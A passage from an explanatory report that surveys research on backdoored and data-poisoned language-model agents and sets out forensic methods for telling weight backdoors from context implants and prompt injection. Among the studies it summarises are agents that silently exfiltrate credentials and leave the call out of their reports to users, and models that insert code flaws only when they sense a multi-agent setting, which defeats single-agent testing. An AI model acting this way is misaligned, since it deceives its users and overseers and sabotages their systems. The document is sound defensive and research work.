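where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. For κ = 0.001, the first part is about 0.022. On average, the edit would then change the probability of any possible next token by at most about 2 percentage points. The proof assumes that triggered and clean inputs are separable inside the model, and it covers only the clean inputs that the attacker took into account.

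Zeng and colleagues checked the first assumption by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before the last gated layer. On new tasks, the classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from clean ones. They needed fewer examples when the trigger appeared in the agent's work or a tool result than when it appeared in the user's request.

The method worked on the open models Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table gives results for the first two, with a trigger that appeared while the agent was working. The edit changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron's last gated layer.

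| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | Activation with the trigger | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None observed |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None observed |

The test of Nemotron without the trigger covered 2,169 recorded runs. The rates measure how often the model predicted the whole command in recorded contexts. An agent acting freely could take a different path and might never reach the point where the command would appear.

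Zeng and colleagues also tested the edited Qwen models on clean tasks from AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger seen during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

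The drop on Terminal-Bench was from 41 completed tasks to 37, out of 88, with one attempt at each. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the results are consistent with either no loss of ability or a modest one.

The harness also affects how often a backdoor activates, because different harnesses require the same command in different formats, and so as different tokens. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit to Qwen using a range of formats and tested it in three harnesses. The edited model predicted the complete action in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered runs in the two harnesses whose formats were used in the fitting, and in 40.0% in a third whose format was new. An investigator who tests suspect weights in a different harness could therefore see a much lower activation rate than the deployed system does.

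This method requires write access to the weights, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft had not seen attackers use it. The edits leave unusual patterns in the weights, which can help someone searching for the edits.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

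Poisoning the training data remains the more accessible route for an attacker who can contribute data but can't change the finished weights. In BadAgent (2024), Wang and colleagues reached success rates of 85% or more with at most 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data. With one fine-tuning method, poisoning 20% of the data gave over 90% success in web navigation but only 35% in operating-system tasks. When the size of the training set is fixed, raising the poisoned share also raises the number of poisoned examples, so comparing shares can't show whether the share or the number matters.

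Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The larger models were trained on more clean text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents failed to install it, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

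The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. An investigator therefore can't rule out poisoning just because suspicious documents make up a tiny fraction of the data.

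The figure of 250 is not a general minimum, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a behaviour more relevant to agents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to make an extra tool call that sent away the user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. With the least random form of decoding, the models made the call in at least 99.6% of trials with the trigger and at most 0.6% of trials without it.

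They then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, but that rate became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A normal-looking training log is therefore little evidence that poisoned data failed to install a backdoor.

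Whether the backdoored agent looks normal depends on which model it is compared with. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent made the right tool call in 88.0% of clean trials, close to the 87.7% for a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poisoned half. The original model scored only 57.3%, so someone who compared the backdoored agent with it would see a large improvement.

The agents also gave normal accounts of their work. With the least random decoding, none of the poisoned models mentioned the extra call in its reply to the user. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The poisoned models had learned to leave the call out because their training examples paired it with replies that didn't mention it. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence that its trigger was absent.

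In the most demanding test so far, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training corpus, then turned the resulting models into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a user's request. At 4 billion parameters, the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

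These figures would be much lower for single tries. If every prompt is equally susceptible, a rate of about 8% per try is enough to produce 92.7% over 32 tries. The average per-try rate must be higher if some prompts are more susceptible than others. A single replay of an incident is therefore even weaker evidence.

A second trigger, a rare string placed in text attached to the task, gave a rate of 10.5% over 32 tries. In a single training run with this trigger, reducing the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500 lowered the rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. With the file-path trigger and the same amount of poison, a different style gave only 3.2%.

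Poisoning changed the models' behaviour very little when the trigger was absent. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. No model produced the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks, and none produced it in more than 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts. The attack rarely worked before the models were trained as agents on clean data, because they didn't yet know the deployed agent's format. A behavioural test at that stage could have missed the backdoor even if it included the trigger.

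### Where normal behaviour breaks down

Matsuoka gives the attacker three aims: the attack should succeed when the trigger is present, the model should work normally when it is absent, and the backdoor should rarely activate by accident. The clean loss helps prevent accidental activations only on inputs similar to the clean training examples. An input with half of the trigger may resemble neither the clean nor the triggered examples, in which case the model's response depends on how it generalises. In the gate example, such an input might score 2 or 4 instead of −10.

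Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how closely an input must match a trigger by giving models random parts of one. In Gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models also responded to text with a similar meaning. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so trigger precision has to be measured for each model.

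Other experiments differ on how closely a prompt must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful replies in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models usually behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger.

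Some of this looseness helps the attacker. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents as on those present in them, with success rates of 92.0% and 92.2% after the first stage of agent training. The trigger was a family of paths, so an investigator who blocked only one would leave the others working.

Poor training can also make the behaviour appear without any part of the trigger. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, this depended mainly on the balance between clean and poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of clean prompts. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit, and some had false trigger rates above 10%. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether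 the model learned the behaviour, while the clean examples trained it not to misbehave when the trigger was absent.

A model can also learn the wrong condition for misbehaving. Zeng and colleagues found that a classifier could predict an upcoming trigger better than chance from the text before it. If a trigger usually appears during payment tasks, for example, a model may associate the malicious action with payments. It could then misbehave before the trigger appears, or in a payment task that never contains it.

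Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose less likely continuations more often, which can expose an otherwise well-hidden backdoor. When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0, their poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of clean prompts. A model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations never made it in 12,000 trials. Training on poisoned data had apparently left the call slightly more likely even without the trigger.

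Even a small false trigger rate can matter in a busy system. At 0.6%, an agent that handles 1,000 clean requests a day would misbehave about six times a day. So the downloaded weights could still be responsible if coder A added the malicious package while working on a ticket without the suspected trigger.

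## How a trigger can activate all agents or only some

If the downloaded model has a backdoor, so do both coders, the tester and the reviewer. The backdoor can make an agent misbehave only if the agent meets up to four conditions:

- It is a carrier, meaning that it runs the backdoored weights.
- The trigger appears in its own context.
- It meets any further condition in the rule, such as having a certain role or permission.
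- Enough of its peers show a signal, if the rule depends on one.

For agent i, let C_i, S_i and R_i equal 1 when the agent is a carrier, sees the trigger and meets the further condition, and 0 otherwise. Let k_i be the number of peers whose visible messages contain the signal, and T the number that the rule requires. The agent is eligible to misbehave when

$$E_i = C_i \, S_i \, R_i \, \mathbf{1}[k_i \ge T]$$

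equals 1. The last factor is 1 if k_i is at least T and 0 if it is smaller. (T is a plain number here, not the trigger test in Matsuoka's formula.) If the rule has no role condition, R_i is 1 for every agent, and if it ignores peers, T is 0.

Suppose the rule is to add a certain package when the context names a certain customer and the agent has permission to install packages. The planner reads a ticket from that customer and passes the name to both coders and the tester. The reviewer receives only the changed code, which doesn't mention the customer.

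| Agent | Runs the backdoored weights | Sees the customer's name | May install packages | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Coder A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tester | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Release agent | No | No | No | No |

Four agents on the team carry the backdoor. Three of them see the trigger, and two of those can act on it. Even those two don't always respond to the trigger, because a model samples its output. If each coder had an independent 80% chance of adding the malicious package, both would add it 64% of the time, exactly one 32% of the time, and neither 4% of the time. So if coder A added the package and coder B didn't, coder B may not have seen the customer's name, or it may have seen the name and happened to produce something else.

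A rule that applies only to agents in certain roles is easy to confuse with a harness that blocks some agents from acting on the rule. If the rule applied to every carrier that saw the name, the tester would also try to install the package, and the harness would refuse. The published software would look the same either way, but the log would contain a refused tool call only if the tester had tried. Matsuoka describes a similar split in a company where every agent has the same dormant rule. Some agents can only draft text, while others can use a command line or cloud accounts and do real damage. Counting harmful actions would therefore undercount the agents in which the backdoor had activated.

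### Why agents with the same weights can fail together

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists the reuse of one model across several agents as a threat, because a single backdoor could then affect them all. It does not test this with an experiment. The best measurements of how often agents with the same weights fail together are of ordinary mistakes rather than backdoors.

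*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored both agents by fixed rules. When both agents used the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, they both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. For two agents that each failed independently on 10% of tasks, that figure would be only about 5%.

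The handoff itself could cause some of the overlap, since the second agent works from what it receives. But the association fell when Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the second agent a different model, so shared weights explain at least part of it. Choosing a model from another vendor made no further measurable difference. This result may not hold for backdoors, because a supplier could have built two differently named models from the same compromised weights.

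Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the same effect without any communication between agents. They ran four small open models separately on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two runs' errors averaged 0.68 when both runs used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. To show what this costs, they calculated how many independent agents a group of N is worth when its errors have correlation ρ:

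$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.70, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents with the same model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%, and using forty didn't help. By the same formula, the team's tester and reviewer would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent checkers at a correlation of 0.68, or 1.4 if they used different models at 0.40. These figures are rough because checking code is a different task and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Giving agents different roles may also help a little. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten agents distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

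A backdoor is only one possible reason for several agents to fail at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can reach the same wrong conclusion. They may make the same mistake separately because they share a base model, or they may shift towards the other agents' apparent views. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between failures that come from the system's design and those that develop as the agents interact. The order of events helps to tell the two kinds apart. If two agents give the same wrong answer before either has read the other's messages, neither can have copied it from the other.

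Unlike a shared blind spot, a shared backdoor makes the agents fail together only when the trigger is present. A team could have few joint failures across many tests without the trigger, and then the coder, tester and reviewer could all misbehave on the first ticket that contains it. Error correlations from those tests therefore give little evidence of how the agents would fail under a backdoor.

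### How a malicious rule reaches many agents

Matsuoka identifies three routes by which an attack can reach a large population of agents:

- **Release:** many users install the same compromised model, adapter or add-on, and something later shows the trigger to all of them, such as a widely sent email.
- **Seeding:** the agents start out clean and pick up a lasting rule from a shared memory, document store or configuration file. A separate piece of text triggers it later.
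- **Peer replication:** one compromised agent passes the rule or the harmful text to other agents, which pass it on again.

In symbols, the attack has enough reach if

$$(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P$$

is true. R_I means that the release reaches enough agents, R_S that seeding does, R_T that the trigger does, and R_P that copying between peers does. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The agents also need enough authority to do harm, and recovery has to fail for the damage to last. Keeping the trigger away from the agents would close the release and seeding routes but leave peer replication open.

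The routes leave different evidence. In a release attack through a model, only agents running the compromised version respond, and they may never have exchanged a message. In the seeding route, misbehavior depends on access to the shared store, whichever model each agent runs. Peer replication should leave a chain of messages in which each agent misbehaves only after hearing from one that already has. Reading a message doesn't change an agent's weights, so an agent on the reference model that picks up a malicious instruction from coder A is the victim of a prompt-level attack, even if coder A has a backdoor in its weights.

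Matsuoka also shows why checking for spread within each type of agent isn't enough. In the example, networked agents can write to shared channels, and more isolated agents read some of the networked agents' output. The figures below are invented and give the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises before someone removes it.

| Compromised agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
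|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

On its own, each type would stop spreading the attack, because a compromised agent produces less than one new case of its own type. Together they keep it going, because networked agents compromise isolated ones, whose output then compromises more networked ones. Calling the four entries a, b, c and d, from left to right and top to bottom, the early spread sustains itself when a and d are below 1 and

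$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14. The overall growth factor, the largest eigenvalue of the table, is 1.092 per generation. In a second invented example, with isolated messaging and faster removal, the growth factor falls to 0.381 and the attack dies out. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of an attack that completed the whole sequence, from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents.

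### When one carrier is enough to harm a team

An attacker may not need to compromise many agents, as research on teams of game-playing agents showed before most work on language-model agents. Earlier attacks on such teams had put a backdoor in every agent or in just one. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) put a backdoor in one of eight soldiers on a team in the strategy game StarCraft. The agents had learned to play through reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for good results. The trigger was a short pattern of movements by an enemy unit near the backdoored soldier.

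Without a backdoor, the teams won about 96% of their games. After the trigger appeared, the backdoored soldier moved away from the battle but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some of them followed it or stopped attacking, which left the others exposed. In the game the researchers describe, the enemy killed all seven clean soldiers and then the backdoored one. With the trigger present, the team won fewer than 10% of its games. Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 91.6%, which they define as the relative fall in the share of games won. In games without the trigger, that version of the attack changed the winning rate by only 3.7%.

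These agents were small neural networks that exchanged no written messages, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But in either kind of system, clean agents can fail because they respond sensibly to a teammate that is behaving badly. Seven of the eight soldiers that died had clean networks, so examining one of the eight at random would probably have revealed no backdoor.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with language models, in which agents had to continue unsafe work that a modified Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had produced. Across four set-ups, these agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks that included the unsafe work. With the unsafe work, the harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agents received a matching malicious request directly. Perhaps an agent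 that takes over a half-finished job assumes that someone has already approved the plan.

The modified model was openly unsafe and had no hidden trigger, and the researchers inserted its work themselves. They did not show harm spreading on its own from one agent to a second and then a third. But the result makes a single backdoored agent a more serious concern for the software team. Coder A could write the malicious change, and the planner and release agent, which run the reference model, might continue the job without having backdoors themselves.

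### A backdoor triggered by signs of a multi-agent system

A company might test the downloaded model by giving it coding tasks in a chat window and checking the code. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, built a model that would pass such a test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write secure code when its prompt described a single agent, and to add one security flaw when the prompt suggested it was part of a multi-agent system. Topology here means how the agents are arranged and connected.

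The researchers wrote 63 short Python tasks covering nine common types of flaw and kept 18 of them out of training. They ran each of these 18 tasks six times under each condition, for 108 trials per condition. Only the description around the task changed between conditions. Some descriptions placed the model in a multi-agent system, for example as a worker under an orchestrating agent, as one of several agents sharing a workspace, or as the recipient of a job from another agent.

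A difference between the conditions had two obvious alternative explanations. The model might have been responding to words such as "agent" and "orchestrator", so one control used many such words to describe a single agent. Or it might have been adding flaws whenever the code seemed unlikely to be checked, so Wang and Mannby varied whether the prompt included a promise of human review.

| Description in the prompt | Human review promised | Trials with a flaw |
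|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | 0 of 108 |
| Single agent | No | 0 of 108 |
| Single agent, with multi-agent vocabulary | Yes | 0 of 108 |
| Multi-agent system | Yes | 105 of 108 |
| Multi-agent system | No | At or near 108 of 108 |

The model wrote secure code for a single agent that nobody would check, and insecure code for a multi-agent system even when a person would review it. This is strong evidence that the described arrangement of agents was the trigger. The original model produced almost no flaws under any condition, so the behaviour came from the fine-tuning.

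These counts come from the researchers' own checks for each type of flaw. Bandit, an independent code scanner, found medium- or high-severity flaws in about 67% of the multi-agent trials and none of the single-agent ones. It recognised six of the nine types at those levels, which probably explains most of the gap.

Wang and Mannby then tested five kinds of multi-agent sign that they had left out of training, such as recent code changes written by bots or messages between agents in a log. A model trained on nine kinds of sign added a flaw in 97.6% of these trials, while one trained on only three did so in 18.5%. The broader training seems to have taught the model something closer to the general idea of a multi-agent system, but it also used more examples, which may account for some of the improvement. The main results held when the researchers repeated the broader training with a different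 random seed and with a second Qwen model made for coding.

An investigator who searched the logs for the exact phrases used in training could miss the trigger, because new descriptions with the same meaning also worked. In a real team, the trigger would be present almost all the time, because harnesses commonly tell each agent its job and which agents it works with. All four carriers in the software team might see the trigger in every call, but only the agents that write code would have a chance to add the flaw. The company would see normal results when it tested the model alone and insecure code whenever it used the team, so it could easily blame the harness.

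The main limit of the study is that the model never worked in a real multi-agent system. The prompt only described other agents, shared files and incoming messages. The study did not test whether the same backdoor would respond to real messages and files that other programs were changing. The tasks were also single functions rather than work in a real code repository, and both models came from the Qwen family. In a small audit, comparing matched single-agent and multi-agent prompts helped reveal the trigger.

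### A backdoor triggered by a count of peers

Xiao and colleagues tested agents that did exchange messages. Each backdoored agent begins its messages with one of several ordinary-looking phrases, which clean agents don't use in this way. It behaves normally until it sees these phrases in enough of its peers' messages, then switches to the attacker's answer.

For agent i in round t, the count is

$$k_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} e(m_{j,t}).$$

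N_i(t) is the set of peers whose messages the agent can see, m_{j,t} is the latest visible message from peer j, and e is 1 if that message contains a signal and 0 otherwise. Each peer therefore adds at most 1 to the count k, however often it repeats the signal. The agent should behave normally while k is below the threshold T and maliciously once k reaches T. The harness doesn't calculate k or give it to the model, so training has to produce weights that respond as though the model were counting.

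Suppose the threshold is 3 and every agent can read all the others' messages. Three carriers won't activate, because each sees signals from only two others (k = 2). A fourth carrier raises k to 3, so all four can activate. In general, k is at most n − 1 in a team with n carriers.

Xiao and colleagues ran teams of eight agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The attacker aimed to make the carriers answer "None". In the table, team accuracy is the share of questions on which the vote was correct.

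| Question set | False trigger rate, three carriers | Attack success rate, four carriers | Team accuracy with no carriers | With three | With four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1% | 99% | 76% | 76% | 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1% | 96% | 73% | 72% | 0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1% | 95% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0% | 98% | 91% | 91% | 1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1% | 99% | 88% | 85% | 0% |
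| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 71% | 70% | 0% |

Adding one carrier took the backdoor from almost never activating to almost always activating. The voting rule explains much of the seemingly even sharper fall in team accuracy. Four activated carriers cast half of the eight votes, so the correct answer could at best tie.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept four carriers in the team and changed only how many signals they could see. With zero, one or two signals, the attacker's answer never won the vote. With three, it won outright on 85% of CommonsenseQA questions, 65% of MMLU questions and 15% of GSM8K questions. Most of the GSM8K votes ended in a tie, so counting only outright wins would have badly understated activation there. Each result comes from only 20 questions, but the change happened at the same number of signals in all three sets.

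Another experiment tested whether many signals from one agent would work. A single agent's message contained four signal phrases, and the other carriers' messages contained none. The agents that read this message never gave the attacker's answer in 240 responses per question set. When the signals came from three different peers, the carriers gave the attacker's answer in 100% of responses on CommonsenseQA and MMLU and 91.3% on GSM8K. The number of phrases alone was therefore not enough to trigger that answer. The model may track which agent sent each signal, or it may only count the messages that contain one.

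The backdoor was less precise in other models. The table below gives averages over the same six question sets, with 20 questions from each.

| Model | False trigger rate, three carriers | Attack success rate, four carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 32% | 69% |
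| Gemma-2-9B | 41% | 38% |

In Gemma, the number of peers made almost no difference on average. Results on tasks with tools were also mixed. On the InjecAgent benchmark, carriers used the attacker's chosen tool in 5% of cases below the threshold and 75% above it. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks, the rates were 3% and 34%. The sharp switch in the main experiment may therefore be close to the best case for an attacker using this method, at least with small models. Xiao and colleagues did not test thresholds above 3.

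Activated carriers also influenced agents with clean weights. In a separate test with sixteen agents and ten rounds of discussion, the clean agents gave the attacker's answer 35% to 63% of the time on five of the question sets, but never on GSM8K. On those five sets, counting the agents that gave the wrong answer would have overstated how many carried the backdoor.

The software team has exactly four carriers, but its members don't all read one another's messages. Suppose the coders see only the planner's instructions, the tester reads notes from both coders, and the reviewer reads notes from both coders and the tester. If every carrier includes a signal, each coder sees 0 signals, the tester sees 2 and the reviewer sees 3. With a threshold of 3, only the reviewer would activate, and it might approve a change it should have rejected.

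If the company then moved coder B to the reference model, the reviewer's count would fall to 2 and the reviewer would behave normally again. The company might conclude that only coder B had been compromised, although three carriers would remain. Testing the reviewer alone would also mislead the company, because the count would be 0. To reproduce the failure, the company would have to give the reviewer the original messages from all three peers. *Containing activated agents and repairing the system* covers LATTE, a defence that Xiao and colleagues tested against this backdoor.

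### Selecting agents through prompts alone

An attacker can make only one agent respond to a trigger without changing any weights. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied systems where a client agent splits a user's request into parts and sends each to a specialised agent. One specialist has a hidden instruction, a context implant, in its prompt template, and the user's request contains a trigger, or "key". The attack can work only if the part with the key reaches the specialist with the altered template.

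They tested each system with neither component, with only the key, with only the altered template, and with both. They also varied how the agents passed work along, using a star, a chain and a branching network. Before they tuned the attack, using both components produced the target behaviour in 23% to 33% of trials, averaged across the three layouts. After tuning, the averages were 60% to 65%, and individual layouts ranged from 30% to 100%.

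Arif and colleagues describe false activations as near zero, but their detailed results include much higher rates. In the chain layout, the altered template alone, without the key, produced the target behaviour in 40% of trials with one model and 50% with another, so the attack was much less selective there than they describe. The researchers also used a formula instead of a real router, and counted a trial as a success if the specialist produced a reserved marker word. The experiments therefore show that an attack can depend on where a request goes, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would cause harm in a real system.

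Even so, the pattern closely resembles a backdoor with a role condition. If two agents run identical clean weights, only the one whose template contains the instruction will respond. That agent can respond to one request but not to the next if the router sends the key elsewhere.

Prompt attacks can also affect agents that never receive the attacker's text directly. *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) describes an attack on a group of agents that debate a question over several rounds. The attacker injected instructions into one of four agents. That agent then wrote messages that appeared to contain the views of several extra agents, all supporting the same wrong answer. The other three agents' inputs were otherwise clean, but they often changed their answers to match the apparent majority.

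On two sets of arithmetic problems, the group's final answer was wrong 56.66% of the time under this attack, compared with 6.67% under an older injection attack and 0% without an attack. The effect remained strong when only one of six agents received the injection. The effect was smaller in a group of four identical Qwen1.5 models answering questions about logical fallacies, where accuracy fell from 94% to 78%. Cui and Du also noticed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, trusted their own first answers more and resisted the attack better than conventional models. Many current agents use reasoning models, so they may be harder to sway than these results suggest.

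In this attack, one agent's message could have the same effect as messages from several peers. In the peer-count experiment, however, four signals in a single message did not activate any carrier. The two experiments used different message formats, and Xiao and colleagues did not test a message made to look as if it came from several agents. To count how many agents supported a harmful action, an investigator should therefore use the harness's record of who sent each message, not the text of the messages.

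## Testing whether the weights or the text cause the behaviour

The harness's log may show that coder A read a certain web page and then added a malicious package, but not whether the page was the cause. Asking another language model to work out the cause from the log is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at picking out the responsible step was about 14% on a benchmark of failed agent runs. Shah instead changes one part of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. An investigator can use the same idea to test whether the weights or the text caused the behaviour, if both are preserved as they were during the incident.

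### Preserving the evidence

The evidence can change within hours, because a working agent keeps rewriting its own memory. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing copies of its disk from before and after various actions. They recovered conversation transcripts, tool calls and results, memory files and old copies of the configuration. But OpenClaw doesn't save the complete context it assembles for each model call, and the files that went into it may have changed since. Depending on the settings, it also deletes entries from its register of helper agents, by default 60 minutes after creating them. The company therefore has to set up the most useful record before anything goes wrong.

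That record should include:

- the final text that the model received at each call, after the chat template had processed it
- the weights, any adapters, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the template and the inference engine
- memory databases, document indexes, startup files, tool descriptions, add-on skills and permissions
- sampling settings, random seeds, the date and time, and the replies of outside services
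- the identifiers that link each message to its sender and each tool result to its call

The identifiers are easy to overlook. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that an investigator may guess correctly which record an agent relied on, but nobody can check the guess without the link the identifiers provide. The replies of outside services matter because a text history alone can't restore hidden state or a service that has since changed, as the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes.

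Matsuoka recommends recording a hash of every component, including those outside the model. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Investigators can use it to show later that the file they tested is the one the agent ran. *AI Integrity* (2026) also recommends hash checks to guard against attackers who replace a legitimate model with a poisoned copy. If the hash matches the publisher's, nobody swapped the file after publication, but the publisher's own model could still contain a backdoor.

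### Replaying the decision with harmless tools

The investigator next copies the agent into an isolated environment with no network access or real credentials. Each tool is replaced with a harmless stand-in that has the same name, description and apparent permissions. The stand-in logs each call and returns the recorded result, but does not carry out commands such as publishing a package. In the software team, the investigator tests one agent at a time and uses recorded messages in place of the other agents.

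The replay should start before the first sign of the harmful action. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads an injected demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay and then issues the refund. The final command only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Similarly, coder A may have written "add this package" in its plan well before it ran the install command. If the replay starts after that plan, a reference model may carry it out, just as clean agents continued unsafe work in the experiment described earlier.

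Starting early creates a different problem, because an agent that runs freely also makes other small choices, which vary between runs. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, found that these differences accumulate until nobody can attribute the final action to the text that changed. They therefore keep the recorded history fixed at every step and compare only the next action. An investigator could use this method to find the decision, then let the agent run freely to see whether it completes the harm.

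The first batch of runs should replay the original run unchanged. If the package never appears in 100 runs, the replay is probably missing something the original run had, or the behaviour is rare. An action with a 1% chance per run would fail to appear in 37% of such batches. Swapping parts of the replay can't explain much until the unchanged version reproduces the action.

### The eight-cell swap test

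The test varies three things, each with a suspect version and a trusted one:

- **Weights:** the downloaded model or the reference model.
- **Standing context:** whatever the harness supplies call after call, such as the system prompt, chat template, memory and tool descriptions. The suspect version comes from the time of the incident, and the clean one from trusted copies.
- **Incoming message:** what the agent read for this task, including the ticket, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. The clean version describes a similar task, with harmless text in place of the suspicious parts.

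Two versions of each of three things give eight combinations, or cells. The invented counts below show the number of runs, out of 100, in which coder A might try to install the malicious package if the cause were a model-level backdoor, a context implant or an injection.

| Weights | Standing context | Incoming message | Model-level backdoor | Context implant | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
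| Suspect | Suspect | Suspect | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Suspect | Clean | Suspect | 94 | 2 | 86 |
| Suspect | Suspect | Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspect | Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference | Suspect | Suspect | 3 | 89 | 85 |
| Reference | Clean | Suspect | 3 | 1 | 87 |
| Reference | Suspect | Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference | Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a backdoor, the count is high only when a model with the suspect weights receives the suspect message, which contains the trigger. Cleaning the standing context doesn't change the count, but installing the reference weights cuts it from 94 to 3. The remaining 3 could be ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two package names. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 97% for the higher rate and 1% to 8% for the lower one.

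With a context implant, counts are high in both models when the suspect standing context is combined with the suspect message, which contains the trigger. With an injection, counts are high in all four cells that contain the suspect message, because the message itself supplies the instruction.

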